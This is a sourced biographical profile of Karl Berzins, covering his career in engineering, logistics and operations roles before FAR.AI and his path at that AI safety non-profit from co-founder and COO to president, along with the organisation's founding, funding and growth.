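# Karl Berzins, co-founder and president of FAR.AI: career and roles

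## Education and work before FAR.AI

Karl Berzins is the co-founder and president of FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit in Berkeley, California, that does research and policy work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Before working in AI safety, Berzins earned a degree in civil engineering and held jobs in trucking, cold storage, office software and navigation equipment.

FAR.AI began in 2022. It conducts research, makes grants, organises meetings for AI researchers and tests models for the companies that build them. In its first seventeen months, it produced 13 academic papers, reached more than 160 machine learning experts through its events and took 40 members into its shared office, according to its own review, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023).

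A chief of staff is an executive's deputy for planning, coordination and special projects. FAR.AI's present chief of staff works with the co-founders on the organisation's priorities and manages its executive office, according to the staff page *Karolina Walęcik*. A chief operating officer (COO) is in charge of an organisation's internal running, such as finance, staff and legal compliance. FAR.AI's COO directly manages the finance, people and business operations departments, according to FindRoles' *Chief Operating Officer*, a job-board copy of a FAR.AI advertisement. President is a senior title whose duties vary between organisations. FAR.AI created the post for Berzins, who was its COO until then. The team page, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, lists the post separately from those of chief executive (Adam Gleave) and COO (Boston Nyer).

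### The sources for the early career

According to the biography on FAR.AI's website, *Karl Berzins*, Berzins holds degrees in engineering and commerce from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. He spent three years in management roles at Swire, a family-owned conglomerate, and was chief of staff at an unnamed Berlin software company. His last employer before FAR.AI was Advanced Navigation, an Australian maker of navigation equipment and robots, where he was head of strategy and also served as acting COO. The biography gives no dates. It isn't an independent source, but it lists job titles without claiming achievements, so there is little in it to exaggerate.

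The me.sh page *Karl Berzins*, which is styled like a LinkedIn profile, gives a fuller list of his employers and job titles, some of which other sources confirm. The page is a poor source, useful only for this list. Its text appears to be software-generated, judging by phrases such as "academic athletics" at UNSW, and its achievements section contains no figures, dates or named projects. It is also out of date, as it still lists Berzins as head of strategy at Advanced Navigation.

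The order of that list is also doubtful. On me.sh, a traineeship at Swire comes first, followed by engineering jobs at Robert Bird Group, including one as an undergraduate engineer. Swire asked its trainees for a recent university degree, according to the employer's own text in Prosple's *Swire Australia*, an undated profile on a graduate careers site. The undergraduate job almost certainly came before the traineeship, since an undergraduate engineer is still a student. The table below puts the posts in a more likely order, although the order of the Swire posts is a guess.

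| Employer | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Bird Group | Undergraduate engineer, graduate engineer | me.sh |
| John Swire & Sons | Management trainee | me.sh |
| Swire Cold Storage | Project engineer | me.sh |
| Kalari (a Swire company) | Demand planner | me.sh, Prosple |
| Kalari | Commercial project manager | me.sh |
| Matterway | Chief of staff | me.sh; FAR.AI's *Karl Berzins*, without the company's name |
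| Advanced Navigation | Operations manager | me.sh |
| Advanced Navigation | Head of strategy | me.sh, FAR.AI's *Karl Berzins* |
| Advanced Navigation | Acting COO | FAR.AI's *Karl Berzins* |
| DAEM Management | Owner (period unknown) | me.sh |

DAEM Management is the least documented entry in Berzins's background before FAR.AI. The only source for it, me.sh, gives neither the company's line of business nor the years, so it could belong almost anywhere in the sequence. The name suggests a small consultancy or a holding company, but that is a guess.

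### UNSW and Robert Bird Group

Berzins's engineering degree was in civil engineering, with honours, according to Prosple, which features his story among those of other graduates. Prosple doesn't list his commerce degree, but it shows only one degree per graduate, and both FAR.AI's *Karl Berzins* and me.sh include the commerce degree. None of the three sources gives a graduation year. The phrase "dual degrees" on me.sh might mean that he took the two together, but the page's wording is too loose to be sure.

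Robert Bird Group is a consulting engineering firm that other companies hire to design structures and plan their construction. It dates from 1982 and has more than 700 staff in ten offices, according to HKTDC's trade directory entry *Robert Bird Group Hong Kong Limited*. Its work covers structural, civil, construction and geotechnical (soil and rock) engineering. On Gradcracker's student recruitment page *Who we are*, the firm describes itself as a specialist consultancy for large and complex projects and a member of Singapore's Surbana Jurong Group.

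The only source for Berzins's time at the firm is again me.sh. The claim is believable, since a civil engineering student would look for work at such a firm, and the two titles (undergraduate, then graduate engineer) fit someone who stayed on after finishing the degree. These are also the only jobs on the list that fall squarely within civil engineering, the profession Berzins trained for.

### Swire

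John Swire & Sons began as a Liverpool trading house in 1816 and opened a Melbourne branch in 1855. According to Prosple, about 2,200 of its roughly 130,000 staff work in Australia and Papua New Guinea. Its Australian companies worked in trucking, cold storage, mining services and building waste recycling, though the group is better known for its airline and property businesses.

Berzins worked for two Swire group companies, Swire Cold Storage and Kalari. Swire Cold Storage, which stores and distributes chilled and frozen goods, grew out of a Brisbane freezer-trucking firm in which Swire took a stake after 1956. Swire brought its refrigerated businesses together under the Cold Storage name in 2004, according to the archive catalogue of SOAS Library in London. Kalari hauls bulk material for mines. In 2011 it had 22 sites, 250 prime movers (tractor units that pull heavy trailers) and more than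 1,000 trailers, according to MHD Supply Chain's *Kalari to open Rockingham depot* (2011). The company's own description, in Projectory's *Kalari Pty Ltd*, mentions more than 100 mining and industrial sites across Australia. Qube, another Australian logistics company, bought Kalari from the group in May 2023.

The four Swire titles on me.sh were probably stages of a single management trainee programme, which moved graduates through Swire's subsidiaries. Prosple describes three rotations: the first in a head office, the second in an operational role, and the third with direct responsibility for leading operations. Assignments lasted 12 to 18 months and usually meant moving to another part of Australia. John Fox, another engineering graduate on the programme, wrote in a first-person account that the placements grew longer and carried more responsibility. After three years, Fox was in the third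 placement and about to start a first post outside the programme.

According to FAR.AI, Berzins's stay at Swire also lasted three years. A trainee who rotated through Swire Cold Storage and Kalari would end up with much the same titles as Berzins, and a Prosple page advertising the programme describes the demand planner's job as a post "at Swire Australia". No source explicitly states that all the posts were placements, and Berzins may, for example, have become commercial project manager after the traineeship ended. But a three-year stay leaves little time for a long career at Kalari afterwards.

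The phrase "management roles" in FAR.AI's *Karl Berzins* is fair but easy to misread. Swire was training general managers, and the last rotation did involve running something, but the titles were early-career ones.

A demand planner forecasts how much customers will need, so that a company can have the stock, vehicles and crews ready in time. A project engineer or project manager keeps a project on budget and on schedule. Fox's placements in Swire's transport arm give some idea of what such jobs involved. On one placement, Fox scheduled trucks and drivers for a mine in outback South Australia and watched the customer's stock levels. On the next, Fox managed the suppliers of a tracking system for the trucks, arranged the installation with operations staff and trained the drivers. These details are evidence about the programme more than about Berzins.

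It is hard to tell when all this happened. The Australian Business Register's *Historical details for ABN 88 000 106 141* shows that John Swire & Sons Pty Ltd changed its name in December 2017. me.sh uses the old name, so the traineeship probably began before then, but this is weak evidence because people often keep using an employer's old name.

### Matterway

The Berlin software company where Berzins was chief of staff is very probably Matterway. FAR.AI's *Karl Berzins* gives his title and the city but doesn't name the company, while me.sh lists him as chief of staff at Matterway without giving a city. Startbase's *matterway*, an entry in a German directory of start-ups, places the firm in Berlin, and the biography of its co-founder and chief executive in Latka's *Anthony Hsiao* describes it as a software start-up there. Berzins is unlikely to have also been chief of staff at another Berlin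 software company.

Matterway makes an assistant that works on top of the web applications an office already uses. According to Matterway's *For IT Professionals*, it guides employees through routine tasks and automates some of the steps by imitating a user's actions on screen, so the customer need not rebuild the underlying systems. The product can connect to machine learning models, though it mainly handles clerical work. The firm was small. Startbase lists 11 to 50 employees, and OfferZen's recruitment profile, *About Matterway*, lists 15 to 50.

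A chief of staff at a company of that size is likely to work closely with the founders and take on tasks that nobody else is responsible for. There is no record of whether Berzins did so, or of how long the job lasted. Startbase lists the company as founded in 2019, which would mean Berzins worked there in Berlin that year or later. But the company's legal name, Productive Mobile AWSM GmbH, differs from its trading name, Matterway, so the business may well be older than the brand.

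### Advanced Navigation

Berzins held his most senior posts before FAR.AI at Advanced Navigation. Xavier Orr and Chris Shaw founded the company in 2012 to sell navigation systems that grew out of Orr's university thesis. Its core product is an inertial navigation system, which calculates its own position from motion and rotation sensors and so keeps working where satellite signals fail. Orr used a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to process the sensor readings, while competitors relied on an algorithm from 1967. When it announced its first large investment round, Advanced Navigation listed NASA, Boeing, Airbus, Tesla and nine of the ten largest defence companies as customers. It also makes robots, including an underwater vehicle called Hydrus.

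The company more than tripled its staff between 2019 and 2022. In 2019 it had about 60 employees and had just raised 20 million Australian dollars, which it planned to spend largely on doubling its staff within a year, according to SmartCompany's *The next Aussie unicorn?*. By November 2022 it had 200 employees and planned to double again, according to The Australian Financial Review's *KKR backs Aussie robotics company in blockbuster $108m raise*. The American investment firm KKR led that second funding round, which brought the total raised to 134 million Australian dollars, according to Advanced Navigation's *KKR Leads AUD 108 Million Series B Funding Round* (2022).

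Berzins most likely worked at Advanced Navigation during that period, since FAR.AI's *Karl Berzins* lists the job directly before FAR.AI, which started in July 2022. He was operations manager and then head of strategy, if me.sh has the order right. Only the FAR.AI biography lists him as acting COO, though me.sh may omit the title because the page is older than the appointment. An acting COO normally fills the post until the company makes a permanent appointment, so the title is evidence that Berzins did the job for a while, but not that Advanced Navigation appointed him permanently.

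It is unclear how much Berzins contributed to the company's growth. The press reports and company announcements about the two investment rounds quote Orr, Shaw and the investors but do not mention Berzins. The claim on me.sh that he drove "sustainable growth" at Advanced Navigation is unsupported.

### Operations, not research

After Robert Bird Group, Berzins held nearly all similar job titles, though his employers had little in common. He planned demand and managed projects in Swire's logistics businesses, assisted an executive at a start-up with a few dozen employees, and then worked on operations and strategy at a company that was hiring dozens of people. Each job involved getting people, money and equipment to the right place at the right time, which is also a large part of a COO's job.

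None of these jobs was in AI research or AI safety. Advanced Navigation comes closest because its products depend on neural networks, but Berzins's titles there were in operations and strategy, and a neural network that estimates an underwater robot's position raises few of the questions FAR.AI works on. There is also no sign that he did research outside these jobs, and FAR.AI's *Karl Berzins* page lists nothing under its publications heading.

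## How FAR.AI was founded and what "co-founder" means here

FAR.AI credits Berzins and Adam Gleave as its two co-founders. According to its own later history, "Adam and Karl" started the organisation in July 2022 because nobody had a plan to make advanced AI safe, and it incorporated that October. The current About page, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, still lists both men as co-founders but no longer includes this history.

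However, Berzins's name does not appear in a job advertisement from July 2022. FAR.AI, then called the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR), posted it on 6 July on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research. The post describes a non-profit led by four AI safety researchers: Ethan Perez, Adam Gleave, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi.

Gleave is a machine learning researcher who has a PhD from UC Berkeley, where Stuart Russell supervised him, and previously worked at Google DeepMind, according to the FAR.AI staff page *Adam Gleave*. He has studied how AI systems can learn what people value, how they fail under deliberate attack and, more recently, how to detect deceptive behaviour in them.

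The stated reasons for starting differ too. In July 2022, FAR's leaders wrote that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no institution to support them and no way to recruit. They had also noticed talented people who wanted to work on AI safety but lacked a stepping stone into the field. Hiring engineers is a sensible answer to these staffing problems. The later reason, the lack of a plan for safe AI, is a much larger problem, and lending engineers to other people's projects would solve it only if some of those people had a good plan. That reason therefore suits a research institute better than it suits the Fund. The two reasons are compatible, though, since the four researchers also said they aimed to reduce existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). There is no statement by Berzins about why he became involved.

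### How the Fund worked

FAR offered researchers what it called "a technical team as a service". A researcher with a promising project would normally have to recruit and manage engineers, often without an institution set up for that. FAR recruited, trained and managed the staff itself and assigned them to the researcher's project. It wanted to hire research engineers on renewable contracts of 6 to 12 months, and freelance communications specialists to help present the results. At first, FAR covered the full cost from its general funding. It planned to charge heavy users at cost later, and to help them raise the money if necessary.

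The announcement compares this with the work of BERI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which provided "operations as a service". BERI hired people mainly when a partner asked for them, and it worked with whole labs, while FAR worked mostly with individuals. FAR also intended to be more selective, favouring the research agendas it thought most promising if more researchers wanted help than it could support. Choosing between agendas meant having opinions about research, which makes FAR's later move towards in-house research less surprising.

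The four leaders, Perez, Gleave, Emmons and Shi, were also the main beneficiaries, because FAR was concentrating on their research agendas. It was also trying out collaborations with the labs of David Krueger at Cambridge and Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley. Perez had recently finished a PhD at New York University, and the other three were still PhD candidates. The announcement is slightly weaker evidence about Berzins because its list of leaders was also a list of researchers whose projects FAR supported, and someone who only ran the organisation might not have been included.

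FAR had four core partners and the equivalent of six full-time staff, according to *Operations Manager*, a job advertisement on its website. It was not yet a legal entity. Players Philanthropy Fund, an existing charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor and held the project's money and legal duties. Donors could give to the charity for FAR's benefit, and FAR invoiced the charity for its spending. FAR could not hire employees directly under this arrangement, so it engaged people as contractors. It told applicants for the operations post that it might convert the contract into a direct hire once it became independent.

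According to its disclosure page, *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI incorporated in October 2022 as a 501(c)(3) research non-profit, a type of American charity exempt from federal income tax. It had operated under the sponsor for most of that year.

### The operations vacancy

The operations manager would be the first member of FAR's operations team. Until then, the executives and other staff had shared the work among themselves. The new manager would begin by taking over their tasks and putting them in order:

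- screening applicants, arranging interviews and preparing contracts
- making financial forecasts, tracking expenses and sending invoices to the sponsor
- choosing suppliers of software, laptops and other equipment
- booking travel and helping staff to relocate
- sorting the e-mail and calendars of key staff

After that, the job would shift towards automating, delegating or outsourcing as much of this as possible. The manager would then have time to help with grant applications, look into the rules for non-profits, interview partners about the support they were getting and shortlist new ones. FAR considered operations experience helpful but did not require it, and did not expect a technical background.

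FAR announced the vacancy on 6 July. The fuller advertisement is undated and may be slightly later, since it has a newer e-mail address, but it is from before FAR became independent. No source connects Berzins with the vacancy. He was probably not yet working as FAR's COO when the advertisement appeared, because FAR described the new manager as the first member of its operations team.

### The first grants

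Funders were supporting the project well before July 2022. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant to the Fund for Alignment Research for salaries and equipment for projects led by Perez on misalignment in language models. Misalignment means that a model's behaviour departs from what people want. Perez planned to hire and supervise four engineers. When Open Philanthropy recommended a second grant for research led by Perez, in August 2022, it noted that this followed "our October 2021 support".

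October 2021 was nine months before the announcement, and the project probably had another name then. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists a grant of the same amount, for the same purpose and the same four engineers, but to the "Language Model Safety Fund". This is almost certainly the same grant, with the recipient's name updated in only one record.

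The older name appears again in the early 2022 recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022), which runs a grant selection process for the investor Jaan Tallinn. The receiving charity was Players Philanthropy Fund, FAR's sponsor. By the second half of the year, the recipient had a new name and its own legal entity, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022). That December, Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* (2022) recorded a grant for the whole organisation instead of for Perez's projects.

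| Date | Recipient | Amount recommended | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 (inferred) | Language Model Safety Fund, or Fund for Alignment Research | $425,800 | Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy |
| First half of 2022 | Language Model Safety Fund, through Players Philanthropy Fund | $582,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| August 2022 | Fund for Alignment Research | $463,693 | Open Philanthropy |
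| Second half of 2022 | Fund for Alignment Research, through FAR AI, Inc. | $524,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| December 2022 | FAR AI | $625,000 | Open Philanthropy |

Most likely, Perez had a project under way by October 2021 to hire engineers for language model research, and that project became FAR or part of it. Perez's fund may have changed its name when the other three researchers joined, or it may have merged with something they were already planning. The July announcement fits either version, because it calls FAR a new organisation but also credits it with finished research, including a method for training language models on written feedback.

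July 2022 is therefore a reasonable date for FAR's public launch under that name, but some of the work began earlier. The descriptions of the 2021 grant and its August 2022 successor name only Perez, omitting Gleave as well as Berzins.

### Who counts as a founder

Perez, Emmons and Shi led FAR when it launched, and Perez had funding before that. But in its history, FAR.AI credits only Gleave and Berzins with starting the organisation, so "co-founder" cannot simply mean someone who led it at the beginning.

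Descriptions of Gleave show how loosely people use such titles. *Adam Gleave*, his personal website, lists him as "Founder & CEO" in the heading and "CEO and co-founder" in the text below. ARC Evals, an AI testing group since renamed METR, calls him "the founder and CEO of FAR" in its profile, also titled *Adam Gleave*. He sits on the group's board. Neither page mentions Berzins, but that counts only slightly against Berzins's title because short biographies often leave out colleagues.

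Berzins may have been a founder of the incorporated charity but not of the sponsored project. Incorporation was a real change because it let the organisation receive grants in its own name and take on its own legal duties. Setting up a charity also takes considerable administrative work, which would suit someone who had been acting COO at Advanced Navigation. But FAR.AI dates its start to July 2022, not October, both in its history and in *What's New at FAR.AI*. The announcements, grant records and staff pages also don't identify who set up the corporation. FAR.AI's application for tax exemption, which it offers for download, is the natural place to check because applicants list a charity's officers and directors on the form.

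There is better evidence that the organisation's work and leadership changed. According to *What's New at FAR.AI*, by December 2023 it was doing most of its research in-house, and Gleave and Berzins led it as chief executive and COO. That review does not mention Perez, Emmons or Shi. If FAR.AI uses "co-founder" to mean a founder of the research institute, Gleave and Berzins are the obvious people to credit.

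The institute grew gradually out of the older organisation and never fully replaced its service, which makes it hard to say when anyone founded it. Its research in 2023 still included attacks on Go-playing programs, learning from language feedback and inverse scaling (the study of tasks on which larger models do worse), all of which were under way or planned in July 2022. It also continued to support outside researchers. Open Philanthropy later recommended $645,750, and then another $2.4 million in 2024, for FAR AI to cover the research expenses of independent researchers whom Perez would mentor, which is close to the original idea of the Fund.

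FAR.AI may also have given Berzins the title for early work. Young organisations sometimes give it to an executive who joins after the launch and then builds much of the organisation. That would explain why he isn't in the July announcement, but no document records such a decision. Early work alone can't have been enough, since Perez's came first.

"Co-founder" probably means that Berzins helped Gleave turn a small sponsored project into an independent research organisation, and then stayed to run it. The 2023 review is good evidence that he stayed to run it, but the claim that he helped make it independent depends mostly on FAR.AI's own history. The title is not evidence that he thought of the original Fund or led it at its launch. There is no public account of how he and Gleave met, and the only joining date is the July 2022 implied by FAR.AI's history. He could have joined later that month,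 which would make FAR.AI's version literally true, or some months afterwards.

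## From chief operating officer to president

Berzins was FAR.AI's COO by December 2023 and became its president between August 2025 and early March 2026. No public job description exists for either post as Berzins held it. The best evidence of what the jobs involved is a review of 2023, a tax return and a series of advertisements for people to work with Berzins or take over as COO. This evidence is fairly good for the COO post but thin for the presidency.

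### The COO's work in 2023

In December 2023, Gleave and Berzins led FAR.AI, which had the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff, according to *What's New at FAR.AI*. Five people did technical work, three worked in operations and one and a half posts went to communications, which leaves two posts for Gleave and Berzins themselves. Berzins therefore probably headed the three-person operations team and wasn't one of the three, although the team's manager isn't named in the review.

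The team supported the researchers, ran FAR.Labs and produced events. FAR.Labs, the shared office in downtown Berkeley, had opened in March 2023 and had about 40 members by the end of the year. Most came from four organisations. FAR.AI was a tenant, alongside AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Members got desks, meeting rooms, call booths and meals, and could attend a weekly seminar.

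A later advertisement, *Co-working Space Manager*, describes the daily work in more detail. The manager would order catering, look after building access, deal with cleaners and other suppliers, show new members around and set up rooms for events of up to 75 people. FAR.AI was hiring for that job in autumn 2025, when it had more than 30 staff. In 2023 a team of three had to do this kind of work alongside everything else, so Berzins may well have done some of it personally.

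FAR.AI counted two workshops in 2023, with around 150 participants in total. One was the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of senior AI scientists from around the world, which FAR.AI ran with the Berkeley research centre CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation. The other was the New Orleans Alignment Workshop, which more than 140 researchers attended just before NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. FAR.AI's list of *Past Events* starts with a San Francisco workshop for 80 researchers in February 2023. Berzins's team probably had little to do with that workshop, since the list credits researchers from AI companies and universities with organising it and the 2023 review doesn't count it.

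### Finance, law and tax in 2024

The most direct evidence of what the COO did is *Business Operations Manager* (2024), a May advertisement for a post that reported to Berzins. FAR.AI had grown to the equivalent of 14 full-time staff and had never had a business operations manager. The new manager would handle budgets, monthly financial reports and purchasing, deal with the accountant, bookkeeper and lawyers, and give the leadership key figures every week. The manager would also work with the COO to build up the organisation's financial and governance systems. Until then, Berzins or the small operations team had presumably done most of this work.

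The manager would also support the projects that FAR.AI fiscally sponsored. FAR.AI had relied on another charity for fiscal sponsorship in 2022, but two years later it was sponsoring the International Dialogue series.

By October 2024 FAR.AI had 17 full-time employees and was looking for someone to handle recruitment, staff policies, compliance with employment law and team events. The new hire would work closely with the COO and the business operations manager, drafting their communications and preparing their reports, according to *Operations Generalist* (2024). This post, too, was the first of its kind at FAR.AI. Berzins's department had now advertised two new jobs within about six months, both of which took routine work off the COO.

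American charities file a public tax return, Form 990, each year. FAR.AI's return for 2024, a copy of which is on the website Siviq, lists Berzins as COO, working 40 hours a week, and as the person who keeps the organisation's books. Berzins was therefore responsible for the financial records but did not necessarily do the bookkeeping, since FAR.AI had a bookkeeper.

FAR.AI spent $8.6 million in 2024, about three times as much as in 2023. Roughly $3.0 million went to research programmes, $2.0 million to events, $1.5 million to research grants and $1.1 million to FAR.Labs. By then the shared office and the sponsored project each had their own director, so the COO was no longer the obvious person to run either day to day.

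The return is also the best source for Berzins's legal standing. It lists three people as officers and one as a "key employee", a tax category for senior managers who are not officers. Siviq's copy separates these labels from the names, but the three officers would be Gleave, the board's secretary and the board's treasurer, which would leave Berzins as the key employee. The return lists three voting board members, and Berzins was not one of them.

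### The search for a new COO

On 1 August 2025 the job site Rise posted FAR.AI's advertisement for a new chief operating officer (COO). The advertisement described Berzins as "currently COO, transitioning into the new role of President". FAR.AI had more than 25 staff and an annual budget above $10 million. It expected to double in size over the next eighteen months and wanted systems that could support growth from about 30 people to more than 75.

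The new COO would oversee finance, human resources, business operations, FAR.Labs, compliance, legal affairs and risk. The first three had their own department heads. FAR.AI asked for at least seven years of experience in leading operations or similar work, but did not require a background in AI or research. Berzins himself had joined from a navigation company.

The table shows how the operations work grew. The 2022 figures come from FAR's vacancy notice for an operations manager.

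| Year | Staff | Operations work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 full-time equivalents | No operations team; executives and other staff shared the work | FAR's vacancy notice |
| 2023 | 11.5 full-time equivalents | Team of three for research support, FAR.Labs and events | *What’s New at FAR.AI* |
| 2024 | 14 full-time equivalents in May, 17 full-time employees in October | First business operations manager and first operations generalist advertised | *Business Operations Manager*, *Operations Generalist* |
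| 2025 | More than 25 | Finance, people and business operations departments; FAR.Labs, compliance, legal affairs and risk | *Chief Operating Officer (COO)* |

We can only infer that Berzins had held the duties in the last row, because the advertisement describes the job FAR.AI wanted done next, and employers often use a vacancy to redesign a post. But the COO's work already included finance, legal affairs and governance in May 2024, and staff matters by that October. The operations team had been responsible for FAR.Labs since 2023. Risk is the only duty not mentioned in earlier sources, though someone at FAR.AI must have been handling insurance and contracts before that work was labelled "risk". Managing three department heads may have been new, or nearly so, because FAR.AI was still hiring its first business operations manager in 2024.

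The list does not include events, although the operations team had produced them in 2023. By autumn 2025, a separate programmes team led by Lindsay Murachver was responsible for them. That team's advertisement for a *Senior Programs and Strategy Manager* describes a post that reported to Murachver, with a secondary line to the chief executive and none to the COO or the president.

### Dating the handover

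The earliest mention found of Berzins serving as president is in *Executive Operations Assistant*, an early March 2026 advertisement on the job site Teal for an assistant to "our CEO, Adam, and President, Karl". He therefore became president in the seven months after the COO advertisement appeared.

The change probably came late in that period. In October 2025, FindRoles still had the COO advertisement, which named Berzins as the current COO, though job boards often leave old text up. An older, undated version of FAR.AI's team page, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, is more useful. It gives Berzins's title as "Co-founder & COO". Its list of 31 staff fits autumn 2025, when FAR.AI's advertisements gave a figure of more than 30. It also shows Jessica Lim as manager of the shared office, a job for which FAR.AI was taking applications until 30 September 2025. If the page was up to date, Berzins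 was still COO at about that time.

The team page listed Boston Nyer as COO by July 2026, but his profile, *Boston Nyer*, has no start date. He may have joined before Berzins became president or some months afterwards. If Nyer joined afterwards, Berzins may have kept running operations as president, or the department heads may have managed without a COO for a while.

Nyer had been head of business operations and treasurer at GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and managed more than $350 million a year. Earlier, at the health non-profit Equalize Health, he was at different times COO, chief financial officer and interim chief executive while it grew from 11 to 37 people. FAR.AI had just grown on a similar scale under Berzins.

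### What the president does

FAR.AI has given no reason for creating the post. The timing suggests that it wanted to free a founder from running departments before the organisation doubled in size, but that is a guess. The title was not entirely new, since the 2024 tax return lists Gleave as "President/CEO". FAR.AI's staff pages don't call him president, so that part of the title was probably a formality.

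Two job advertisements give some idea of the president's work. In the first, FAR.AI sought a COO who would look for partnerships, funding and ways to build capacity "in coordination with the President and CEO". This work concerns growth and outside relations, which suggests that Berzins was moving away from internal management. But the three executives were to share it, and the advertisement doesn't describe how they would divide it.

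The second is the advertisement for an assistant. According to a fuller copy on CareerBuilder, *Executive Operations Assistant*, the assistant would report to both Gleave and Berzins and would:

- prepare presentations for the two of them to give
- find people for them to meet, for example at conferences, and write briefings
- make sure that their direct reports came prepared to one-to-one meetings
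- answer e-mail from government partners and deal with AI companies
- help with fundraising and recruiting

A president with this kind of support manages some people, travels, meets outsiders and probably helps to raise money. But FAR.AI describes almost every task as belonging to "the CEO & President" jointly, so the text would read the same if Gleave handled most of the presentations and government e-mail while Berzins did most of the recruiting. The text is good evidence that Berzins still had an executive's workload, but it gives little indication of which tasks were his.

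Other people's roles narrow down Berzins's possible duties a little. Nyer runs operations, and the post that plans the main events has a secondary reporting line to Gleave. Edward Yee, listed on the older team page as head of strategic projects, is now chief growth officer, a title that could well cover partnerships and fundraising. Business operations has its own head, and by spring 2026 that team also handled the paperwork for grants FAR.AI gave and received, according to *Business Operations Manager*, a later advertisement with the same title as the one from 2024. None of this clearly shows which duties are left for a president. Berzins may work mainly as Gleave's partner on whatever is most pressing, as co-founders often do, but no document confirms this.

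Under the consulting policy in *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI's leadership must approve each paid engagement as a fit with its mission. The policy doesn't define "leadership", but the current team page, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, lists Gleave, Nyer, Yee and Berzins under that heading, so Berzins presumably has a say in these decisions.

Berzins did not join the board when he became president. Its members are still Gleave, Lawrence Chan as secretary and Sawyer Bernath as treasurer. Gleave is the only executive among them, so he outranks Berzins in governance as well as in title. The tax returns on FAR.AI's website stop at 2024, before Berzins changed posts, so they don't show whether he has since become an officer in the legal sense.

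### The organisation Berzins helps to lead

FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in funding commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The main funders included Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Commitments can cover several years, so the sum is not directly comparable with the $8.6 million FAR.AI spent in 2024. The announcement credits no individual with raising the money, and Berzins was still COO for much or all of 2025.

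FAR.AI planned to use it to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a team for technical work on AI policy, train at least 20 fellows a year and hold three Alignment Workshops a year instead of two. By July 2026 the team page listed 20 technical staff out of 43 in all, which was steady growth but well below the planned pace.

The Alignment Workshops have grown as well. The London workshop in March 2026 drew more than 200 people, compared with about 140 in New Orleans, and another followed in Seoul in July. In May FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, held a workshop for over 100 researchers and engineers on how outsiders can check claims about an AI system without full access to it, as *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) recounts. At the end of July, *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026) announced the organization's first office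 abroad. Operating in a second country means following its employment and tax rules, which is primarily work for Nyer's departments. There is no evidence of Berzins's personal part in any of these projects.

### Public statements

Berzins is not known to have set out a view on AI safety, or on how to run an organisation that works on it, in any talk, interview or essay. The staff page *Karl Berzins* lists no publications or news items, but this means little by itself, because Nyer's page lists none either and an operations executive has no particular reason to publish papers.

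The workshops are a better test, since FAR.AI runs them and could easily give its president a speaking slot. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) lists more than 30 speakers, but Berzins is not among them. Gleave opened the London programme with a talk on why AI needs a shared safety standard like those engineers use for bridges and reactors, and FAR.AI researcher Kellin Pelrine spoke about AI and persuasion.
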